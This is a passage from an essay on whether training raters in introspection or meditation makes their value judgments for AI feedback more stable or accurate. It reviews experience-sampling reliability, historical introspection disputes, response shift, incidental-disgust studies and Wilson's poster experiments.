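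Lapping-Carr and Heavey argue that people need several rounds of practice because they have seldom had to describe their inner lives precisely. They must learn to keep to a single moment and set aside their assumptions about what they usually think or feel. *What goes on in the resting-state?*, a brain-scanning study that used DES, gives the example of Jane, a participant who felt fidgety and noticed the dark gray of a piece of plastic. Without training, she would probably have reported that she was thinking about moving and about the plastic, when she was sensing these things rather than thinking about them.

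Hurlburt and Heavey (2002), in *Interobserver Reliability of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, tested whether different interviewers reach the same conclusions. They separately interviewed ten students about the same 60 moments and recorded which kinds of experience each moment contained. Five kinds were common enough to analyze individually.

| Kind of experience | Share of moments | Interviewers agreed | Kappa |
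|---|---|---|---|
| Mental images | 32% | 97% | 0.92 |
| Inner speech | 31% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Feelings | 24% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Thinking without words or images | 21% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Sensory awareness | 22% | 83% | 0.52 |

Kappa adjusts the rate of agreement for how often the interviewers would agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of moments on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Each interviewer found sensory awareness in roughly 22% of the moments. By chance, both would report it in about 5% of moments and both would rule it out in about 61%, so $p_e$ is 0.66. They actually agreed on 83% of the moments, so $p_o$ is 0.83, which is only about halfway from $p_e$ to 1.

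They had trouble with cases such as chest pain, which could be part of someone's anxiety or a sensation the person was noticing for its own sake. A rater might similarly struggle to tell whether they feel uneasy about a response or are just tired and tense.

This is good agreement for interviews about private experience, and one of the two interviewers began the study as a skeptic. But each student described the moment to the first interviewer before describing it to the second, and may have repeated a description that took shape in the first conversation. Hurlburt and Heavey recognize this risk and acknowledge that high agreement doesn't prove the reports were accurate. They reply that every student insisted their descriptions were accurate, but this isn't independent evidence.

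The study also doesn't show that people improve with practice. Hurlburt and Heavey counted the first of the three sampling days as training and left it out of the analysis, so we can't see whether agreement rose. Even if it did, participants might have learned to use words as the interviewers do without observing themselves any better.

Brain scans could provide a more independent check. McKelvie (2018), in *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?*, notes that Hurlburt's team has gathered evidence that brain activity differs between the kinds of experience DES identifies. McKelvie also cautions that a DES report is an attempt to describe the experience faithfully, not the untouched experience itself. If someone reports inner speech and their brain activity fits that report, we have some reason to believe them. But the scan wouldn't show what part their inner speech played in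 their preferring one letter to another.

### Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel's disagreement

In *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2007) worked through one person's reports together to try to determine how much we should believe a careful report when nobody else can observe what it describes. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, had called for psychologists to abandon research that relies too trustingly on introspection. The two interviewed Melanie, a recent college graduate, about moments when her beeper had sounded, and published the transcripts along with their arguments about them.

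Hurlburt argues that people are often wrong about their inner lives because researchers ask them the wrong questions. Questionnaires ask about long periods or about what someone is generally like, so people answer from their beliefs about themselves. Lapping-Carr and Heavey report that questionnaire answers about inner speech did not correlate with DES results. They take this as evidence against the questionnaires, but it could also be evidence against DES, or against both.

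Schwitzgebel's doubts apply even when a sincere person describes a recent moment to a careful interviewer. Melanie could have misjudged her experience, or filled in gaps between the beep and the interview. The two authors could ask whether a report was plausible, but they had no recording of her experience to compare it with. Their discussion moved from whether introspection is reliable in general to which of Melanie's reports to believe. This approach seems sensible for raters too, since someone might be reliable about noticing irritation but not about what caused it.

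Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2011) later discussed an objection from the philosopher Christopher Hill in *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions*. Hill thinks it is futile to look for a method free of assumptions, because people need concepts to describe their experience and those concepts come from some theory. He therefore recommends teaching participants better, scientifically supported concepts. The lesson on emotion words did something similar. DES takes the opposite approach, asking participants to set aside their assumptions as far as they can.

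Teaching a panel of raters a shared vocabulary will make their reports easier to compare, but the raters may start to find whatever the vocabulary has a word for. If they describe everything in their own terms instead, their reports may be faithful but impossible for developers to combine.

Piccinini (2011), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, defends DES as a legitimate scientific method. Other investigators can learn the procedure and apply it themselves, which is a requirement for checking anyone's results. Meeting that requirement wasn't enough to settle psychology's old dispute over thoughts without images, and a method that meets it can still produce the same mistake each time.

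The choice of interview also affects what researchers find. *Comparing Two Methods for Exploring Consciousness* (2024) reports an exploratory study in which four people did a mental imagery task and were interviewed with both methods. DES produced more fine detail about the images, while the elicitation interview produced more information about how the experience took place. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a developer who used only one method would get a partial account.

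### Leading questions

Elicitation interviewers try not to suggest answers in their questions, but this is difficult to keep up for half an hour. Rodolphe's interviewer asked whether he saw the woman as a photo or as a person, and he said as a person. The interviewer also asked whether he felt "something special, a feeling, a voice", and he said he thought it was frustration. Petitmengin and colleagues later list seeing a face as a person as a feature of choosing by feeling, but at least in Rodolphe's case, the interviewer had introduced the distinction between a photo and a person.

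The interviewer in the face experiment also knew about the swaps. The researchers considered using someone who didn't, but they wanted to stay close to the original experiment, in which one person both swapped the photos and asked the questions. They argue that the interviewer's knowledge did little harm. They could check the recordings to make sure the interviewer gave no hints about the chosen face, and an interviewer who hoped people would catch the swap could only try harder to help them remember, which is the purpose of the interview.

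The first argument is reasonable, but the second doesn't cover what happened after the interview. The interviewer's expression might have encouraged a participant to object as they turned over the photo. Someone also had to decide during the debriefing whether a hesitant answer counted as a detection. The researchers could have left that decision to a colleague who didn't know which choices had involved an interview.

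A good interview may depend on a personal connection. Heimann and colleagues found that researchers judge the quality of an elicitation interview partly by the contact between interviewer and interviewee. Trust probably helps people describe uncertain or embarrassing experiences, but it may also make them want to give the rich account the interviewer seems to hope for.

Høffding and colleagues accept that interviewers influence what people report. They see an interview as a joint investigation in which the description takes shape partly during the conversation. They also question Petitmengin's language of re-living, because a person who seems to be back in the moment is still remembering and reinterpreting it. They think interviewers should deal with mistakes by pointing out contradictions, asking for more detail, and abandoning interviews that remain unclear. They add that people would be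 unlikely to describe their experiences so consistently if they didn't know what they were experiencing.

People can tell a consistent story that isn't true, so consistency is a useful but imperfect test. In the original face experiment, Johansson and Hall's team compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones and found no significant difference in features such as certainty and specificity. In three of the four failures that Petitmengin and colleagues analyzed, the students had given especially detailed and coherent descriptions but didn't recognize that the photo was wrong. The researchers consider these descriptions authentic and blame the students' weak visual memory. They may be right, but coherence then doesn't show that an account is accurate.

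Høffding and colleagues' best evidence comes from the practical results of interviews. After interviews with Petitmengin's team, some people with epilepsy became better at anticipating their seizures. Martiny's interviews with people with cerebral palsy led to new rehabilitation programs, which Høffding and colleagues describe as successful. The epilepsy work can be checked against whether a seizure follows the warning signs, while Tom's account of the budget list has no such outside check. The rehabilitation programs are weaker evidence because they could have worked for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the interviews.

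Høffding and colleagues also argue that a skeptic who rejects all reports of experience would undermine science, which begins with what scientists experience. That may be true, but a developer doesn't need to be that skeptical. The developer can believe that Tom felt relieved and still doubt that relief was the reason for his choice.

An interview may also change a rater's preference, even if the questions are neutral. Lapping-Carr and Heavey cite research in which people who had thought deeply about their attitudes gave reports that predicted their behavior less well than simple rating scales did. If Tom decides after the interview that he prefers the short refusal, he may have corrected a careless choice, or the interview may have given him a new preference. The developer would at least need to keep both labels. If the same interviewer spoke to every rater, a habit such as asking about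 feelings more often than facts could push many of the revised labels in one direction.

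## Does training make reports more stable, or only more alike?

Agreement among trained observers is weak evidence that they are right if one interviewer's habits can push the whole panel in the same direction. Psychologists ran into this problem in an old dispute over whether people can think without images, when trained observers at two laboratories reached opposite conclusions.

### Two schools of trained observers

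*Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) gives an example of a thought without words or images. A man watches two workers carry a load of bricks and wonders whether they will drop it, but he doesn't picture the bricks falling or say anything to himself. Psychologists in Oswald Külpe's group at Würzburg, in Germany, reported many such thoughts. Edward Titchener's group at Cornell denied that they existed, believing that a well-trained observer who looked hard enough would always find at least a faint image.

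Angell wrote in *Imageless Thought* that a considerable party of psychologists believed much of our thinking goes on without any discernible image. Some also claimed that deliberate action could begin from a "pure thought".

Inexperience can't explain the disagreement. According to *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended* (Schwitzgebel, 2004), psychologists of the period normally published reports only from observers with graduate training in the subject. Wilhelm Wundt, who taught both Titchener and Külpe, reputedly rejected data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 laboratory observations. Titchener's training manual was about 1,600 pages long. He knew that training could bias people, but he thought beginners were already biased by common sense and the language they had grown up with.

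One of Titchener's exercises taught students to hear the faint extra note that people can sometimes hear when two pure tones sound together. Its pitch corresponds to the difference between the two frequencies. Students started with an easy pair, 1,584 and 1,980 hertz, which produces an extra note at 396 hertz, two octaves below the lower tone. Later they practiced with quieter and shorter tones. The instructor could check a student by playing several notes and asking which was closest to the one they heard. The instructor knew the right pitch from theory, so a student who only imagined the extra note would probably choose the wrong one.

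Schwitzgebel wonders whether this exercise trains introspection at all, because listening for the extra note feels to him just like listening for a faint sound in the room. He concludes that the exercise does help people describe their experience, by giving them a name for one part of it.

Titchener had no such check for the "flight of colors", the series of afterimages that follows a bright light. A student sat in a dark room for five minutes, stared at a bright window for 20 seconds, then closed their eyes and described what they saw. Titchener wrote that beginners' reports were chaotic, but that practiced observers came to agree on the sequence blue, green, yellow, red, blue, green. In 1913 Homuth, who demanded several months of practice, instead reported that the center of his afterimage was mainly blue alternating with shades of violet and pink, and that it ended in brownish yellow.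 Later researchers disagreed about whether the sequence was consistent at all, and some pointed out that earlier experiments had used different lighting conditions.

The consistency of Titchener's observers is hard to interpret because his instructions required students to repeat the exercise until they gave similar reports every time. They may also have known they were supposed to settle on one sequence, which Schwitzgebel suggests could have influenced their reports.

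The dispute about thinking was even harder to settle. The Cornell group could reply that Würzburg observers who reported no image had missed a faint one, and the Würzburg group could reply that Cornell observers who found a faint image had created it by looking for it. The Würzburg observers also described their thoughts from memory. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, who had used this method, later argued that failing to recall an image doesn't prove there wasn't one. Hurlburt and Akhter think it may be impossible to distinguish an extremely faint image from no image.

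The training also gave observers the categories for their answers. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) argued that describing an experience means breaking it into its simplest elements, though he admitted that psychologists didn't yet agree on what those elements were. A Cornell observer who had a thought without an image may have had no accepted category for it.

Titchener would have objected to some of what developers might want from trained observers. He thought introspection could describe an experience but not reveal its cause, so he would have accepted Tom's report of relief but not relief as the reason for his choice. He also taught observers to avoid the "stimulus error", describing an object instead of the experience it produces. For a rater, describing the object is usually fine, because a developer learns more from "The letter doesn't answer his question" than from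 "I felt uneasy while reading."

### Objections to the textbook account

In *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, Costall (2006) disputes most of the usual textbook history, in which introspection was psychology's main method until disagreements like this one discredited it. Early psychologists also measured reaction times and memory, so introspection never dominated the field, and it never disappeared either. Wundt, whom textbooks often blame for the method, was one of the harshest critics of Titchener's and Külpe's research. Costall adds that scientists in every field disagree, and that people may give different reports because their experiences differ.

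*Introspection and the Würzburg School* also attributes the method's collapse less to flaws in the method than to how the Würzburg group practiced it, to historical events, and to the deaths and departures of the group's leading members.

In 1993 Monson and Hurlburt reexamined the original reports from both laboratories. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, they concluded that the observers had mostly agreed about what the experience was like, but that the laboratories disagreed about how to interpret it, particularly whether it revealed a new element of thought. If that is right, the training damaged people's observations less than the textbooks suggest. But Hurlburt has a stake in this conclusion, because he also finds thoughts without words or images in his beeper studies and cites the old reports in support.

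His studies suggest that some of the old disagreement may also have been between people who thought in different ways and described themselves correctly. In a sample of 30 students, such thoughts appeared in 22% of the recorded moments, but the share for individual students ranged from 0%, for eight of them, to 80%.

A developer could reduce this kind of confusion by having raters write down what they noticed before they classify it. Two raters may both notice that a reply keeps returning to the user's loneliness, then disagree about whether to call it manipulative. If the developer records only their labels, it can't tell that they noticed the same thing.

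### How two observers can agree and both be wrong

As Costall points out, observers within each laboratory did agree with one another. A small example shows why this wasn't very reassuring.

Suppose 60 of 100 thoughts contain an image, and we somehow know which. Eva and Max trained at the same school, where they learned to count even a vague sense of direction as a faint image. Both correctly report all 60 images. Each also wrongly reports an image in 30 of the other 40 thoughts, and they share 29 of these mistakes.

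Eva and Max are each wrong about 30 of the 100 thoughts, but they agree about 98. Their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.89, as high as the figure for inner speech in Hurlburt and Heavey's study.

The mistake is to treat them as independent witnesses. If two people are each right with probability $a$, whether or not there is an image, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

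$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Someone who applied this formula to the 98% agreement would conclude that Eva and Max were each right about 99% of the time, when each was right 70% of the time.

Another observer, Lena, belongs to a school that counts only vivid images. She reports an image in 30 of the 60 thoughts that contain one and in none of the others. She is also right 70% of the time, but she and Eva agree on only 40 thoughts. Their disagreement is more useful to a researcher than the agreement between Eva and Max because it shows that somebody is wrong, though not who.

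Titchener saw the value of this at least once. During a dispute over how the strength of a sensation depends on what causes it, he called for observers "prejudiced or prepossessed both for and against" the method. Schwitzgebel thinks this was good advice, but notes that Titchener generally preferred to trust observers he had trained himself.

### When practice changes the meaning of a question

Comparing people's reports from before and after training can also be misleading, because people may understand the questions differently afterward. This is called response shift. Bartos, Posadas and colleagues (2023), in *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, explain that people may adopt a stricter standard, change their priorities, or come to understand the concept being measured differently.

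They illustrate this with the statement "I perceive my feelings and emotions without having to react to them." A beginner who hasn't paid much attention to her reactions answers "sometimes true". During a mindfulness course she notices how often she reacts and learns to react less. Afterwards she judges herself by a higher standard and again answers "sometimes true", so her score stays the same even though she has improved.

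Bartos and colleagues tried to measure this effect in 31 music students who took a 23-week course in mindfulness and yoga. The students filled in a mindfulness questionnaire in January, nine weeks into the course, and again after it ended. Immediately afterward, they answered the same questions a third time, rating how they had been in January. Researchers call this a then-test.

| What the students rated | When they rated it | Average score |
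|---|---|---|
| Themselves in January | January | 129.00 |
| Themselves in January | After the course | 121.81 |
| Themselves after the course | After the course | 134.55 |

The usual comparison, between the first and last rows, shows an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations. The improvement is 0.60 if the baseline is the students' later view of January. The difference between the two estimates is especially large for questions about observing one's experience, where the estimated gain rises from 0.14 to 0.47.

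Bartos and colleagues take this as evidence that response shift had hidden part of the benefit. But students who believed the course had helped them may instead have misremembered being worse off than they were. If students who hadn't taken the course also looked back on January less favorably, that would point to memory, but the researchers had no suitable comparison group. The pandemic lockdown also began between the two dates, and only 44 of the original 82 students completed the later questionnaires. The researchers excluded another 13 for their previous experience of yoga or meditation.

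*Examining the Factor Structure of the 39-Item and 15-Item Versions* looked for changes in meaning without relying on participants' memory. It compared how 238 people with recurrent depression answered the same questionnaire before and after mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. If the questions mean the same thing both times, answers should group together in much the same way. The grouping changed, so the scores before and after may not be comparable. The therapy may also have changed how the skills the questionnaire measures are related, which would alter the grouping even if everyone read the questions as before.

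The study advises researchers to consider leaving out the questions about observing when they compare scores before and after a course. Scores on those questions rose by 0.61 standard deviations, the largest gain among the questionnaire's five parts. This is awkward for anyone selecting trained observers, because they would most naturally look for a high observing score.

Raters could change in a similar way. Suppose a rater's average harm score for a set of responses falls from 60 to 50 after a meditation course. The rater may now find the responses less harmful, or may be reserving 60 for something worse. Choosing between two responses avoids part of this problem because there is no scale to reinterpret. But a rater who has come to think that kindness requires bluntness may start to prefer the short refusal to the brother, and researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone that the rater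 now means something different by "kind".

### Would trained raters repeat their own judgments?

Trials such as Baird's and Schmidt's compared people's performance before and after a meditation course. This comparison doesn't show whether someone who has finished the course gives the same answer twice, so the trials offer no direct evidence that training makes judgments more stable. The elicitation interviews offer none either, because each student described a choice only once.

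A question about an experience is hard to repeat because the experience is over. In the ReSource Project, participants answered questions about their thoughts, feelings and bodies before and after daily meditation, some for nine months. Kok and Singer (2016) used these reports in *Phenomenological Fingerprints of Four Meditations* to study how different practices change a person's state. If someone felt calm on Monday and distracted on Tuesday, both reports could be accurate, so the differences between them don't measure unreliability.

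Kok and Singer also asked participants how sure they were that they had reported their thoughts accurately, but left the answers out of their analysis because participants found the question hard to understand. A developer who wants trained raters to judge the quality of their own introspection might have the same difficulty, even with people who meditate several times a week.

Preference labels are easier to test because the responses being compared stay the same. Researchers could randomly assign raters to meditation, interview training or an active control, then have them label the same pairs of responses twice, two weeks apart. Abercrombie and colleagues ran the repeat-labeling part with untrained raters, who gave the same label about 74% of the time.

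Such a study should also measure agreement between raters. Suppose 60% of raters lean toward the warm letter and 40% toward the short refusal, and each rater picks the one they lean toward 80% of the time. The table compares this starting point with two possible effects of training.

| | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Two raters give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 51% |
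| Every rater stops wavering | 100% | 52% |
| Every rater learns to pick the warm letter 90% of the time | 82% | 82% |

A company that measured only agreement between raters would see a large benefit from training them all in the same convention, but little from helping them recognize what they already prefer.

A rater, human or AI, can also repeat every answer by always picking the longer letter. People may also remember what they chose two weeks ago and stick to it. Researchers could reduce these problems by including pairs that differ only in length and by mixing the repeated pairs with many new ones. They would also need to compare groups, because 50 pairs are too few to measure one person's repeat rate precisely. A rater whose true rate is 74% could easily score from 62% to 86%.

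### Tasters and job assessors

Other fields that train people to make judgments don't always want them to make the final choice. Food companies use trained panels to describe a product, for instance by scoring the bitterness of a coffee against reference samples. To find out whether people like the coffee, they ask ordinary consumers. A shared vocabulary and scale make the panel's descriptions easier to compare, but people who have practiced picking a flavor apart may no longer taste coffee the way customers do.

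Schwitzgebel notes that Gestalt psychologists, who emphasized how people experience things as wholes, raised a similar objection to Titchener's methods. They thought his kind of training made observers report isolated sensations and neglect the whole. A rater who has learned to track each slight feeling of relief or irritation could likewise overlook how the letter would strike the person who asked for it. A developer might follow the food companies and ask trained observers to describe how a response affects them, and ask ordinary users which response they prefer. The comparison with food is limited, because value-laden feedback also covers what is harmful or fair, which isn't a matter of taste.

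Employers have the opposite worry when managers assess staff, because they want different managers to give the same work the same score. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains what each quality on the rating form means and what good and poor performance look like. Managers then score practice cases and learn how their scores compare with the intended ones.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. It combined more than four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis. Scoring an employee's work is also much more like scoring a chatbot's answer than detecting a heartbeat is.

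One experiment tested the components of the training separately. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The lessons about the shared standard made raters agree more but didn't make them more accurate. Titchener's exercise with tones had the useful components, since students practiced and the instructor could check their answers. A meditation course offers plenty of practice, but the teacher usually has nothing to check students' reports against.

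Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. For the letters to the brother, a developer would first have to decide whose scores to use. If raters are supposed to apply the company's policy, the company can provide the scores itself, and frame-of-reference training teaches the policy more directly than meditation does. But this training, like screening applicants for agreement, would be the wrong choice for raters who are supposed to represent the public.

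## Does better self-knowledge lead to better value judgments?

Even if some form of training makes raters better at observing their own minds, their labels will improve only if this also changes how they judge. There is no answer key for the two letters to the brother to show whether it has.

### Four meanings of "better"

Without an answer key, a "better" judgment could mean at least four things.

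| A better judgment is... | How to check | A bad judgment that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | Ask the same question again later | A rater always picks the longer letter |
| Less moved by irrelevant features | Change the order or wording and see if the answer changes | A rater has a firm prejudice |
| Closer to what the rater endorses on reflection | Ask if they stand by it after thinking it over | A rater talks themselves into a poor choice |
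| Morally right | No agreed method | None |

Tom, the rater who may have picked the warm letter out of relief at its tidy list, could do well on one of these and badly on another. If he picks the same letter every time, he is consistent. If he would switch to the short refusal when the list's formatting was removed, his choice depended on an irrelevant feature. If he learned that the formatting had influenced him and wished he had chosen differently, his label didn't match what he endorses on reflection.

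Psychologists' experiments can reveal mistakes in moral judgments, even though they don't measure whether a judgment is morally right. If someone calls the same act acceptable under one description and wrong under another, at least one of those answers is mistaken.

### Telling emotions apart

The best evidence for the proposal concerns irrelevant features. In *Morality in high definition*, Cameron, Payne and Doris (2013) tested whether people who can tell their emotions apart are less swayed by what psychologists call incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to what they are judging. A rater's guilt about a relative they once turned down would be another incidental emotion.

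McMahon (2016) describes both of the team's experiments in *Personality and Moral Judgment*. In the first, participants saw disgusting pictures before judging how wrong it was to break various social taboos. The researchers scored participants' emotional granularity from their ratings of how strongly they would feel several emotions in everyday situations. Only people with low scores judged more harshly after seeing the disgusting pictures.

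Careless answers can look like fine distinctions on this measure. Someone who clicked at random would also have made random moral judgments, which the pictures wouldn't have affected. The first experiment therefore can't show that emotional skill protected anyone from the pictures' influence.

The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to training at random. Everyone looked at six unpleasant pictures for ten seconds each. The training group read examples of how to label emotions, then rated how much anger, disgust, fear, guilt and sadness each picture made them feel. The control group rated only how good or bad they felt. In the moral judgment task that followed, disgusting pictures made the control group's judgments harsher but had no apparent effect on the training group's.

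If that result is right, raters could gain some protection from a very short exercise. But the exercise may have worked by reminding people, as they rated their disgust at one picture after another, that the pictures were causing it, rather than through self-knowledge. McMahon cites earlier research in which people were less likely to misattribute a feeling once they knew its source, so a warning about the pictures might have worked as well.

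The training group also judged more harshly overall than the control group. If a developer gave raters this exercise, it might remove one irrelevant influence but also make all their labels harsher. The experiment can't show which group's severity was right.

Follow-up attempts have been discouraging, but their evidence is weak. *Relevance of Emotions in Morality* (Heffner and Cameron, 2013), a student project supervised by Payne, found no sign that telling emotions apart changed the effect of disgust. However, participants judged only a few behaviors and seem to have based later answers on their earlier ones.

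McMahon had 193 students rate practices from other cultures, each shown with a disgusting or a neutral picture. The students' skill at telling emotions apart made no difference to how the pictures affected their ratings. But McMahon paired the two kinds of picture with different practices. For example, a neutral picture accompanied cutting out part of a talkative child's tongue, while a disgusting one accompanied a pregnant woman having sex with other men to have a healthier baby. The pictures seemed to have the opposite effect from earlier studies, but that may only be because the practices in one set were worse. The instructions also told everyone to try to ignore the pictures.

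### Does disgust change moral judgments at all?

Telling emotions apart can't protect people from disgust if disgust doesn't affect their judgments. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would move a typical person to about the 54th percentile of people who weren't disgusted. There was some evidence of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate to −0.01. The paper also describes its estimate as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced an effect.

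A later replication also weakened the case for the theory. In the original experiment, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and those who had the bitter drink judged six acts more harshly. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* repeated this with 1,137 people in 11 studies. Judgments were somewhat harsher after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not harsher than after the sweet one. Overall, the results favored no effect over the original finding.

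Defenders of Cameron and colleagues could reply that their theory predicts a small average effect, because disgust should influence only people who confuse their emotions. If half of the population does, an average effect of 0.11 would mean an effect of 0.22 in that half, which might be worth correcting. But if the true average is about zero, the effect in that half must also be about zero, unless disgust makes the other half more lenient.

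Disgust may also matter less than other unpleasant feelings. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offenses while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second study, though, the vomit led to harsher punishments for violations of purity than for other wrongs, so disgust might affect only some kinds of judgment.

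Irrelevant influences may still affect raters, since position clearly affected people's choice of stockings. But relief at a tidy list and a preference for the item on the right are quite different from disgust, and the preference may not involve an emotion at all. Even if Cameron and colleagues' result held up, we still wouldn't know whether an emotionally skilled rater could resist either influence.

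### Jam, courses and posters

Introspection can also make choices worse, at least when people look for reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't.

A second study asked 243 students which college courses they preferred. Some analyzed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. The second problem could affect raters who have to score each response on a long list of qualities before choosing the response they prefer.

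Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for jam, because liking a brand that the tasters don't isn't a mistake. The "experts" on the courses were students who had evaluated them. Wilson recognized this weakness, and his next experiment tested whether people were still happy with their choice weeks later.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of major and their career plans. Each student then rated the posters and picked one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

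In the control group, 20 of 21 students took a poster of a painting. Among those who had analyzed their reasons, 14 of 22 did, and the rest took a humorous poster. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the students to ask whether they still had their poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it, as well as how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a combined score centered on zero, compared with 0.26 for the control group (p = 0.02).

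Wilson and colleagues think the damage happens in several steps. Someone glances at a Monet poster and likes it without knowing why. Asked for reasons, they give whatever is easiest to put into words, perhaps that a haystack is a dull subject. They then adopt the opinion those reasons support and choose a different poster. Once it is on the wall, they stop analyzing it, their usual taste returns, and they regret the choice.

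The students' written reasons fit this account. They listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although hardly anyone in the control group wanted one. For the paintings, the counts were closer (1.59 against 1.20). The opinions implied by these lists correlated strongly with the ratings the students gave afterwards (0.93 on average).

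The same thing could happen to a rater who prefers the short refusal because its tone feels right. The long letter has more parts to mention, such as a friendly greeting, a budget and an offer of help, and listing them might persuade the rater to choose it. If many raters did this, asking for reasons would push their labels toward longer answers. They probably wouldn't notice. When they chose their posters, the students who had analyzed their reasons liked them as much as the control group liked theirs, and in earlier studies analyzing reasons hadn't reduced people's confidence.

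Students who analyzed their reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than control students who took one. This doesn't fit the explanation so well, because if people regret a poster when their reasons led them to the wrong one, these students should have been content. Some may have switched from one painting to the other, or the difference may be due to chance, because the groups were small. Wilson and colleagues warn that comparing students by the poster they chose isn't conclusive.

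The effect also seems to depend on what people know. It was strongest among students who had taken few art courses and almost absent among the others, though the difference between the two groups' effects was not statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind will usually support their first reaction. Wilson and colleagues also expect that giving reasons does little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as they are for a can opener. Explaining a choice might therefore be safer for a pharmacist comparing two answers about a medicine dose than for a rater comparing two letters.

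It also isn't clear that a moral judgment gets worse when thinking about reasons changes it. The poster experiment comes close to measuring what people endorse on reflection, since the students had weeks to live with their choice. But a rater never has to live with the letter to the brother, so regret is a poor guide to whether they chose well. First reactions can also be unjust, and Wilson and colleagues give racial prejudice as an example of a feeling that people might do well to change by examining the reasons behind it. A rater who dislikes a reply because of its dialect might find, when asked why, that they have no reason they would want to defend.

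### Describing a feeling without explaining it

Defenders of trained introspection can fairly reply to the poster experiment that elicitation interviewers avoid asking why, and that meditation teachers usually ask people to notice a feeling, not explain it. Wilson and colleagues agree that the distinction matters. They cite studies in which focusing on feelings without explaining them didn't change people's attitudes the way analyzing reasons did. So the experiment is better evidence against asking raters for written justifications before they choose than against teaching them to meditate.

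Avoiding harm, though, is different from improving a judgment. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on a feeling can strengthen it. This would help a rater whose first reaction was sound. But if Tom focused on his relief at the tidy list, he might prefer the warm letter even more, for the same irrelevant reason. His labels could become more consistent but also more influenced by formatting. To judge better, he would have to notice both his relief and its cause.

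Describing an experience can also impair memory of it. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in which people who described a face later remembered it less well. Petitmengin's interviews seem to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because participants pictured the face.

A more direct test would add a third group to the poster experiment, whose members would describe what they noticed and felt as they looked at each poster, without saying why they liked it. If they were as satisfied as the control group weeks later, description would be harmless for this kind of choice. They would have to be more satisfied for the result to show that description helps.

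### Short exercises against bias

A more ambitious hope is that mindfulness makes people less biased in general. *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases* (Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues, 2025) tested one version of this idea. It used the psychologist Ellen Langer's definition of mindfulness, which is actively noticing new things and considering other perspectives. This isn't meditation, but a developer would also hope that trained raters notice more and judge less automatically.

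An earlier trial with 109 people had reported that a brief online exercise of this kind greatly improved performance on tests of cognitive bias. Thiedmann and colleagues ran two larger trials, with 591 and 335 people, and registered their plans in advance. The first tested what was supposed to be the main component of the exercise, using 11 bias tasks, and the second tested the whole exercise, using 13. In both trials, people who did the exercise performed no better than a control group that did nothing. When the researchers reanalyzed the original trial's data, they found no difference either.

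Comparisons with a group that does nothing usually favor the training, so the lack of any benefit is more convincing. But in the second trial, the exercise also didn't make people more mindful in Langer's sense. The trials therefore show that this exercise doesn't work, but not whether people who did become more mindful would be less biased.

Thiedmann and colleagues found that performance on the bias tasks was related to meditation practice, but also to age, gender and how reflectively people think. Nobody had assigned participants to meditate. This relationship is too weak a basis for choosing raters.

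Two experiments with actual mindfulness practice had a more worrying result. In a dissertation, Vieth compared brief mindfulness exercises with relaxation and with a passive control group. Mindfulness increased the effect of stereotypes on people's decisions, while relaxation reduced it. Vieth points out that this conflicts with theory and previous research, so it would be rash to conclude that meditation makes people prejudiced. Experienced meditators might also respond differently to the exercises. Still, stereotypes are the kind of irrelevant influence that developers would most want raters to resist.

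### Do moral philosophers judge more steadily?

Brief exercises can't show what years of practice might do. Moral philosophers are a stronger test, since they spend their careers examining value judgments, including their own. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that such practice would make experts' intuitions more reliable.

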